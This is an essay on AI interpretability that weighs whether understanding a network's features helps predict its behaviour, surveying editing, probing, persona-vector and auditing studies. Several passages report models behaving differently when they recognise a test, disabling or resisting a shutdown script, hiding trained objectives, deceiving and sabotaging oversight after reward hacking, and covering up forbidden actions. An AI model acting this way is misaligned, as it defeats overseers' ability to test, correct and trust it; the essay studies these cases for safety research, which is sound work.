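Defenders of relevant features can reply that human concepts change. Nobody had the concept of a gene or an isotope until scientists needed it, and de Regt and Dieks allow that a theory can become intelligible as people gain the skills to use it. A feature that means nothing to anyone today might therefore be like an unfamiliar term in a new science. Chalmers similarly allows that thought logs may need new notation for propositions that no existing language can express.

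Othello-GPT supports this reply. Researchers started with other concepts, and the board became easy to read from the model's activations once they tried "mine" and "yours". But anyone who has played a board game already knows what "mine" means, so the researchers only had to apply a familiar idea in a new place.

Lisa Schut and colleagues went further with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any person. They searched its activations for concepts missing from human games, then taught some of them to four grandmasters through chess puzzles. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This is encouraging, but four players is a small group, and the researchers had kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. The grandmasters could also have learned to choose these moves without being able to say what the moves have in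 common.

People can sometimes understand a feature they can't perceive. Astronomers can't see what a star is made of, but they can measure its light with an instrument and work out its composition from the dark lines in the spectrum. Similarly, anyone can understand that a network adds up half the pixels in a picture and subtracts the rest, even though nobody could do this by eye.

But the reply works only for concepts that people can state or learn in a reasonable time, and a network may use hundreds of thousands of features. Even one feature can take too long to state or learn. If the 10,000 pixels follow no pattern, the only full description of the feature is a list of which pixels to add and which to subtract. A person who knows how the feature works can explain why a faint change made the network mistake a dog for a cat, but would need the list to identify which faint change would do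 it.

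## Whether prediction follows from understanding

According to the relevant-features view, anyone who understands a system can predict what it will do. Neural networks may be a counterexample, because someone can understand why faint changes to an image make a network mistake dogs for cats and still be unable to say which change will cause the mistake. A sailor who predicts high water from a tide table without understanding the tides is not a counterexample, since the reverse claim, that anyone who can predict a system understands it, is not part of the view.

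### Explanation and prediction

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that explanation and prediction have the same structure. On his account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular circumstances. Suppose a pipe burst overnight because water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full and sealed, and the temperature fell far below zero. Anyone who had known all this the evening before could have used the same argument to predict the burst. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, points to a passage in which Hempel connects understanding to prediction as well. On his view, we understand why something happened when we see that it was to be expected.

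A good prediction can fail to explain what it predicts, which counts against the view that prediction and explanation have the same structure. The standard counterexample is a falling barometer, which predicts a storm quite reliably but doesn't explain it, since pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't cause one. Low air pressure accounts for both the falling reading and the storm.

Hempel also held that every good explanation could have served as a prediction, and he defended this claim more firmly than its converse. Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary theory is a counterexample. In a more recent example, biologists can explain why most dinosaurs died out by citing an asteroid and its effect on their food, but nobody could have predicted the extinction from evolutionary theory, because the theory doesn't cover asteroids. Scriven also discussed paresis, a brain disease that develops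 only in people with untreated syphilis. Doctors explain a case of paresis by citing the syphilis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis.

Hempel replied that the syphilis is only part of an explanation. A complete explanation would identify what made this patient different, and so would have allowed a prediction. His reply preserves the thesis, but it also implies that doctors and biologists have very few complete explanations.

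Interventionists can accept a weaker link. An explanation that shows what would have happened had things been different supports conditional predictions. Evolutionary theory doesn't predict an asteroid, but a biologist can use it to work out which animals would suffer most if one struck. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Heather Douglas argues that explanations also help people think of new predictions by organising what they know, and that testing those predictions helps show whether the explanation is good. The predictions can be about events other than the one explained. Someone who blames ice for the burst pipe can predict that the full, unheated pipe next door will burst too. An explanation that never leads to a new prediction is suspect, because it could be a story made up to fit the facts.

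Scriven's excuse, that an unforeseen outside event can upset a prediction, applies less to a neural network. Researchers can know the network's weights and input exactly, and no such event comes between the input and the answer. If they understand how the network handles an input but still can't predict its answer, their understanding is probably incomplete. The excuse applies better to predictions about which inputs people will give the network or how further training will change it.

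### Whether accurate models cost understanding

Chirimuuta argues that accurate prediction in neuroscience increasingly comes without understanding. To let people control a robotic arm by thought, researchers record neurons in the motor cortex, which controls movement, and work out which way the person means to move. For nearly three decades they could do this with the population vector algorithm, which dates from 1986. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and its firing rate differs from its average in proportion to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one. The algorithm multiplies each preferred direction by this difference and adds up the results.

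Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and the person means to move 30 degrees above right. The differences are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The total is 1.73 to the right and 1 upwards, which is 30 degrees above right. Anyone can see how this works and where it will fail. It also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, which neuroscientists now think is false. If twice as many neurons preferred right and left, the total would be 3.46 to the right and 1 upwards, and the algorithm would report 16 degrees. (When people control a device in real time, their brains compensate for this error.)

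Newer decoders use artificial neural networks, which are more accurate but much harder to follow. Chirimuuta argues that writing out their equations wouldn't solve this problem, because the equations are nonlinear and have far too many terms. De Regt and Dieks had similarly argued that an oracle that predicted every observation correctly would not be a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how it produced its predictions.

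Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model is different from understanding a phenomenon with the model's help. A complicated model can help neuroscientists understand the brain, even if the model is never easy to understand, as long as they are willing to analyse it and combine the results with other evidence. Crook and Kästner also separate two reasons why a network is opaque. The first is that nobody wrote an explanation into it, which later analysis might put right, and the second is that the explanation might turn out to be complicated, which analysis can't change.

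This is a good answer for neuroscientists, but it helps less when people want to understand the network itself. Crook and Kästner concede that individual models may become harder to understand as they predict better. Descriptions of a network could have the same problem, since those short enough to grasp may predict poorly. More accurate ones may be too long to grasp, and an exact copy of the network would predict all its answers without explaining them.

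Anyone who can run a network can already predict its answer to a given input. Someone who understands the network has to be able to do more, such as predict which kinds of input will cause mistakes, what a change to the network will do, or how the network will behave after more training.

### Three things a prediction can be about

Tests of features involve at least three kinds of prediction:

- **The effect of an intervention.** If researchers strengthen a feature or edit a layer, what will the network do?
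- **Behaviour on similar inputs.** Having studied some prompts, can they predict what happens on others of the same kind?
- **Behaviour in new conditions.** Do the predictions still hold when the inputs change in kind, or after further training?

Accurate predictions under some conditions don't guarantee accurate predictions under others. Someone who doesn't know that switch 1 triggers an override in the switch machine may still correctly predict what the six-hundredth switch will do on 999 days out of a thousand. That accuracy won't last if a new operator starts using switch 1 every day.

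### Choosing where to edit a fact

Interventions ought to be the easiest case, because researchers usually identify features by intervening. One method, causal tracing, looks for the place where a language model stores a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Tracing then has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
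2. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers.
3. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

ROME is a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights in one layer, which its designers chose using tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this made sense. It compared the tracing result at a layer with ROME's success at writing a false fact into that layer, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced correctly.

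At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, edits did slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing result (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The difference between tracing and editing explains why tracing results didn't predict editing success better than ROME's high scores do. Tracing restores activations after damage to the prompt, while ROME changes weights and leaves the prompt alone. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict, but Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, measures of success and models. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, so that an edit had to recover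 the right answer from a noisy prompt, tracing results partly predicted success. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

A successful edit is also poor evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Earlier researchers used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (components that move information from one word to another) in the language model Alpaca-7B. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at random heads usually had little effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

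Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained the best edit they could for each set of heads instead of using a fixed recipe. At the chosen heads, the new edits worked about as well as retraining the model to be truthful. At random heads, they often worked just as well. Editing a single head was as effective for five of the 24 heads picked at random. A successful edit at particular heads therefore doesn't show that they are the only ones that matter.

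Later results on editing facts are mixed:

- *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could change facts almost perfectly in nearly any part of any layer. The location did affect how well the change carried over to other wordings and how much it harmed the model's other abilities.
- *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a single layer that was best for most facts, and notes that existing methods of choosing layers had failed to find the best one.
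- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing matched the best layers for editing very closely in one (a rank correlation of 0.98) and poorly in the other (0.33).
- In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on one test of generalisation, compared with 70.9 for always editing the last three layers. A method that chose layers separately for each input scored 76.3.

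Tracing can therefore help researchers choose where to edit some models, but so far they have found out which models only by trying the edits. Tracing may still correctly identify where a model recalls a fact. The mistake was to assume that the same place would be the best one for changing the fact.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

The best evidence that understanding a mechanism helps with prediction comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests whether a known mechanism can be used to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model, will get an answer wrong.

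In one task, the model reads a price and two limits and says whether the price is between them. Researchers already had a good account of how such models do this. The model checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers yes if both are true. Researchers also knew which part of the model's activations held these intermediate results.

The method, counterfactual simulation, uses the swaps described earlier for the adding network. To judge the model's answer to a new question, the researchers copied one intermediate result from that question into several others that the model was known to answer correctly. If the answers to those other questions then changed as the algorithm predicted, the model had probably worked out the new question properly. If not, its answer to the new question was more likely to be wrong.

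They compared this with two simpler methods. One used the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. The other was a linear probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using activations at the end of the prompt. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs, and the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

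Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the second task, the model has to identify who received the mango, and the new condition uses names from another language.

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
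| Probe at end of prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Probe on the mechanism's features | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On familiar prices, both probes were more accurate than counterfactual simulation, the method based on the mechanism. Someone who had tested only similar inputs would have chosen a probe, which did little better than guessing once the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation lost much less accuracy and did best in eight of the ten new conditions that Huang and colleagues tried.

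The two probes are useful to compare because they differ only in which activations they read. Both did worse in the new conditions, but the one that read the mechanism's own features did less badly. This supports the idea that features a network uses predict its behaviour more reliably than features that merely accompany a right answer.

However, some features in early layers had strong causal effects in the swapping test but were poor at predicting mistakes. The model probably computed these features correctly even when its answer was wrong, and made its errors later. Researchers could therefore predict what an intervention on such a feature would do and still not know when the model would fail.

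These results are also limited as evidence about prediction. The method predicts whether an answer is right, not what the model will say, and it has to run the model on the new question and then on several others. This makes it more like a check on an answer than a forecast. It also needs a task that people have already analysed. For one of the five tasks, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects called MMLU, the researchers understood only how the model turns its choice into a letter. The gain from this partial understanding was correspondingly small. With distracting text added, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence.

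### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Huang and colleagues started from mechanisms that people had already worked out. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to supply the features when nobody has worked out the mechanisms. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how useful such features were for detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B.

The autoencoder's features were expected to do well in new conditions. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a layer's activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to do so.

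To make the test difficult, the researchers disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and used different jailbreaks for training and testing. They also made harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999 in the new conditions, on the same scale as before. Single features from the autoencoder did much worse and didn't fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

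Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded information. When the researchers trained a probe on its reconstruction of the activations, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. Details that seemed irrelevant on the familiar prompts mattered on the new ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using 113 data sets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. The study tested whether someone who already had five ordinary methods would benefit from adding probes based on sparse autoencoders. The new probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 data sets, but adding them slightly lowered average accuracy. They also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some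 labels were wrong. On eight data sets with altered test examples, they often did worse than a simple probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the probes relied on irrelevant features. One probe for the phrase "living room" used a feature for scientific equipment. Dropping features that an AI model judged irrelevant improved the scores on two of the three data sets they examined, but only by 0.02 and 0.05.

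*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports a more mixed result on the task of telling whether a question could be answered. On familiar data, the best single features were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for linear probes. A few of these features matched the linear probe on one new data set, and both methods did badly on another.

A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the features might be disappointing. The researchers made artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9% of those features, though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. If the same is true of language models, we can learn more from these tests about the tool than about the value of knowing a network's real features.

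Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that even an autoencoder that found every feature perfectly might not produce better probes, because the experiment really tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a complete and clear set of concepts should have worked better, and that a gap this large suggests the autoencoder had missed the right ones. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that harmful intent is a human concept and the model might use a slightly different one, so a fairer test would be to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse. This objection seems to me to limit what the probes could show about the model, but not to justify using them to detect harmful requests.

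The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues understand their data. While preparing it, they noticed that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmless from harmful prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training the probes, so the features may have contributed to the ordinary probe's success.

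*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes can also fail, on new combinations of familiar concepts. The triangle of "car", "dog" and "tree" shows how. A car with a dog gives activations (0.5, 0.87), and a dog with a tree gives (−1, 0). A probe that adds the two numbers and answers "car" when the total is positive is right about both. But a car with a tree gives (0.5, −0.87), which totals −0.37, so the probe misses the car. Sparse autoencoders also failed on new combinations. In a toy example, the researchers succeeded by computing separately for each input which few features best accounted for the activations.

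### Predicting what further training will do

Running a copy of a network won't reveal how it will behave after training that hasn't happened yet, so this is a prediction for which understanding could be especially valuable. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues attempted it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction that stands for a character trait, such as flattery. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start with a description of the trait, collect activations from answers that show it and answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

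*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on many data sets and measured how far each model's activations moved along the vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. Movement along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of that trait the model then showed (0.76 to 0.97). Movement along the vector for a different trait also correlated with how much of the trait appeared, though less strongly (0.34 to 0.86), so part of the signal was probably a general change for the worse. They also made forecasts before fine-tuning, by comparing the training answers with the model's own answers along each vector, and could identify data likely to cause a shift.

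Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, and it began to behave badly in others. For example, a version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and intervened on each. A "toxic persona" feature, which is active on speech by morally dubious characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The increase in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. However, they had already used nine of the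 misaligned models to rank the features, so this separation is weaker evidence of prediction than it would otherwise be.

A more demanding test mixed good and bad training data. When only 5% of the data was bad, the feature's activation rose noticeably, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Bad behaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. The feature did indicate what more bad data would do, but the experiment does not show that the models trained on 5% bad data were themselves dangerous.

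Better evidence comes from another model, which the researchers had trained on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It also scored 0% on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and wider tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The feature indicated bad behaviour that the main test had missed. The researchers acknowledge that they already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and that it was easy to produce.

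Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this with four open models. They chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested bad or good behaviour, and strengthening 25 of them made a well-behaved model misbehave. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had this effect, so the descriptions helped predict which interventions would work.

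Other predictions failed. How much a feature had increased during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it would affect behaviour. Weakening a feature that could make a well-behaved model misbehave did not necessarily correct a model that already misbehaved.

The most revealing failure was a prediction about training data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the top documents increased the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases. If the features control the behaviour, the models should have started to misbehave. But when the researchers turned documents for three of the features into training conversations, keeping their human-written content and tone, the models trained on them mostly became incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was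 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

Conversations that an AI model wrote on the same themes worked better, producing up to 10.4% misaligned answers with little incoherence. Conversations based on random documents produced 4.0% in the same model. The themes therefore mattered, but so did either the form of the text or its authorship by a model, which the features did not indicate.

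Features may also help to predict whether training will succeed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 runs that began from different random seeds. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well the answer to the later task could be read from each model's activations. This measure correlated with later success on new kinds of input at 0.64 under one form of fine-tuning, which accounts for only about 41% of the variation between runs, and at 0.32 under the ordinary form. Summaries of the activations' overall shape were almost useless as predictors, with correlations of 0.16 at most.

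### Finding behaviour that nobody has described

In all these experiments, researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to predict. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model without knowing which behaviour to look for. The model had been trained to pursue a secret objective, which was to get high scores from the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Its training text described odd biases in these programs, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and the model wrote its answers to fit them.

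Three of the four teams identified the model's objective. They had its weights and training data, and some used sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. Knowing the objective helped predict the model's behavior because the model also catered to preferences that were described in its training data but that it had never been trained to satisfy, which a list of its past oddities would not have included.

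The audit doesn't show that the features were necessary, since the successful teams also had the training data. Marks later noted that searching the data by meaning, without looking inside the model, was a good alternative.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

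With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined or changed activations helped with some models, especially those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the easier of these models, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

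Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence about a model's hidden behaviour without helping the investigating agent to identify it. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, or couldn't tell the useful evidence from noise. At other times it had the evidence but still failed to work out what the model would do. These results are for one agent, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

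## The view that partial understanding, or none, will do

In *AuditBench*, the tool that helped most in uncovering hidden behaviour used no information from inside the models. Because of results like this, some researchers doubt that anyone should try to understand a whole network through its features. Some would settle for as much understanding as a practical task requires. Others would explain how networks learn, or describe what networks do before asking how they do it. One group hopes that machines can find the explanations, even if no person understands them.

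### As much understanding as a task requires

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to work out everything that happens inside a network. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were disappointed with the progress they and others had made, and thought researchers could do more for AI safety by working directly on practical problems.

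Their main example comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour before releasing it. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. This happened because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested and then chose the most ethical action, not because it had become perfectly well behaved.

Anthropic's researchers reduced this awareness with a very simple method. As Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, they recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one saying the model was being tested and the other saying it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first, much as researchers do to find a persona vector.

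Researchers derived a vector from one pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers knew very little about how the model recognised a test, but no method based on sparse autoencoders did better.

The model's awareness of the tests was already a good reason to distrust the 0%, but the 8% is hard to interpret too. If prompts about tests also make the model more careful in general, subtracting the vector would have removed some of that care, and the extra misbehaviour might never occur in real use. The DeepMind team considered a similar possibility and thought it unlikely. The true rate could also be higher than 8%, because subtracting the vector removed only part of the awareness. Researchers can't choose between these readings without knowing more about what the vector represents.

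The DeepMind team now judges its research by "proxy tasks", which can be tried on today's models and would show progress towards a goal for future ones. For example, researchers might try to discover a goal that others have secretly trained into a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A badly chosen task can mislead. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" might get a perfect score and still miss a model that lies strategically.

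The team began using such tasks because of its work on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, the researchers mainly tried to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable. They learned far more by testing whether the features helped detect harmful requests, a task on which simple probes did better. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for generating possible explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

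Researchers don't always need to look inside a model. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which might have been a sign that it was trying to preserve itself. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

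This is an explanation by interventionist standards, since the researchers found something the behaviour depended on and changed it. The relevant feature was in the prompt rather than the activations. But the explanation may not hold for other models, since researchers at another organisation found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the extra instruction.

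The DeepMind team now holds a less ambitious version of the relevant-features view. It thinks networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It is willing to leave the tail unexplained. One reason is that the errors in sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. Another is that when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so a part that matters can seem irrelevant. The team also cited superposition as an obstacle, but if Cammarata is right that most neurons are already legible, this obstacle is much smaller than it seemed in 2025.

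### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team had also tried for years to break networks down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. By December 2026, according to Lindsey, it had shifted towards research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the shift is that models can increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so people may learn less from what they do write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this kind of unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers who can read a model's activations may catch problems that no longer show up in its text.

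Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have done things that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. They can often answer these questions without a complete account of the network.

The team Lindsey leads at Anthropic, called the "psych team" in the podcast *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), also describes models at higher levels than neurons and circuits. Recent projects at Anthropic cover the emotion concepts that affect a model's behaviour and the "workspace" of unspoken words that the Jacobian lens reveals. In another project, the researchers trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary sentences. They acknowledge that a translation can describe things the activations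 do not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to it.

This change gives up little of the relevant-features view, which never required the features to be small. The psychological description "the model knew it was in a test" explains the 0% better than a long list of neurons would. But researchers still have to check that the details such a description leaves out are conditionally irrelevant.

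### Whether practical tasks crowd out understanding

Critics of the pragmatic approach object that improving a score is different from learning something true about a model. Studying activations takes more work than trying different prompts, but researchers who do either have to compete on the same task. The critics argue that the research that survives will therefore be whatever scores best, even if it teaches nobody anything. Some add that the most important discoveries are hard to justify in advance. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have said what use their theories would be within ten years.

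Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding. Any explanation should yield a prediction that could be false. For instance, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it answer harmful requests. They agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

How well this answers the critics depends on which predictions researchers test. In the experiment on price ranges, a team whose proxy task used only familiar currencies would have chosen a simple probe and dropped the method based on the model's mechanism. It would never have learned that this method worked much better once the currency changed.

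Time limits make this mistake more likely. The DeepMind team aims to check after about two weeks whether an idea is working. It allows extensions, and such a check can save researchers from wasting months. But an explanation that becomes useful only when several parts are in place may look like a failure at every check before then.

### Explaining how networks learn

Perhaps researchers should explain training rather than individual trained networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of training is emerging, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". It would predict broad quantities, such as a network's average error during training, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

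They point out that nothing about training is hidden. Researchers know the network's design, its data, how they measure its error and the rule that updates its weights, and they can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that these interact in complicated ways. But some simplified networks are easy enough to analyse exactly, and others become simpler if researchers treat their layers as infinitely wide. Simple laws also describe how error falls as networks and data sets grow.

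One of the simplest cases is a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, that multiplies its input by both. Suppose the correct output is always *s* times the input. If the input is 1 and the step size is 0.01, training changes the weights at each step as follows:

change in *a* = 0.01 × *b* × (*s* − *ab*)

change in *b* = 0.01 × *a* × (*s* − *ab*)

Suppose *s* is 1 and both weights start at 0.01. After 300 steps, the product *ab* is only about 0.04, because each weight grows slowly while the other is small. It then rises quickly, to about 0.5 after 460 steps and 0.94 after 600. A network with a single weight would already reach 95% of *s* after 300 steps.

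If *s* is 0.5 instead, the product takes about 850 steps to get halfway. Under suitable starting conditions, a larger network of this kind learns like many such pairs side by side, each learning one pattern in the data. We can therefore explain, without inspecting any features, why the network seems to learn nothing for a while and then improves suddenly, and why it learns strong patterns before weak ones.

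But a network that only multiplies is far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues admit that engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. Even a mature theory of averages might fail to predict rare behaviour.

Learning mechanics is compatible with the relevant-features view. It also leaves out detail to make a system understandable, but it studies training, which Lillicrap and Kording already thought people understood better than the trained network. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and expect each to help the other. Someone investigating one model's misbehaviour will still need to study that model, just as a biologist can't explain one animal's illness with physics alone.

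### Describing behaviour first

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that researchers need a better description of what models do before they can explain how they do it. They imagine that a company releases the "Newformer", a model with a completely new design that outperforms every existing language model. No laboratory can afford to train another, and smaller versions don't behave the same way. Methods that depend on the internal design of current models would probably be useless, but researchers could immediately compare the Newformer's behaviour with that of older models, for example by checking whether it repeats itself as often or whether spelling mistakes confuse it as easily.

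Something similar has already happened. Before transformers, the design behind today's language models, many models carried a memory from word to word, and researchers developed ways to visualise the "gates" that controlled it. Transformers have no such gates, and they replaced the older models before anyone had a good theory of how those models worked.

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating a phrase. They measure how much a rule *B* reveals about a model *M* by how far it reduces uncertainty about the output:

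information = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *B*)

Here *H*(*M*) is the uncertainty about the output without the rule, in bits, and *H*(*M* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains with it.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of a set of questions and "no" to the rest. Without a rule, each answer carries one bit of uncertainty. A rule that is right about 90% of the answers of each kind leaves about 0.47 bits per answer, so over 1,000 answers it saves about 530 bits. The rule is worth having if it takes fewer than 530 bits to write down, or about 66 ordinary characters. An exact copy of the model would leave no uncertainty if the model always gave the same answer to the same question, but the copy would be enormously long, and Holtzman and colleagues don't count it as progress towards an explanation.

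They see the catalogue as a guide to mechanisms rather than a replacement for them. In one case, researchers noticed that transformers could copy unfamiliar names from earlier in a text. Others then looked for the parts responsible and found attention heads that do the copying. This led them to "induction heads", which continue more general patterns from earlier in the text and seem to help models learn from examples in a prompt.

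Their proposal is therefore mainly about the order of research and is compatible with the relevant-features view. Someone who stopped at the catalogue would be rejecting that view, and would have something like the sailor's tide table. Stopping there is risky because a catalogue can miss what happens outside tests. A catalogue of Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in Anthropic's tests would have recorded no misbehaviour, because the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

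### Explanations that no person has to grasp

The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky once traced, step by step, how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. The cortex has proved much harder to explain in this way. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), Ölveczky suggests that neuroscientists may need a new concept of understanding. More radically, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI safety, hopes that a program can find explanations of neural networks and use them to predict dangerous behaviour, whether or not anyone can follow the explanations.

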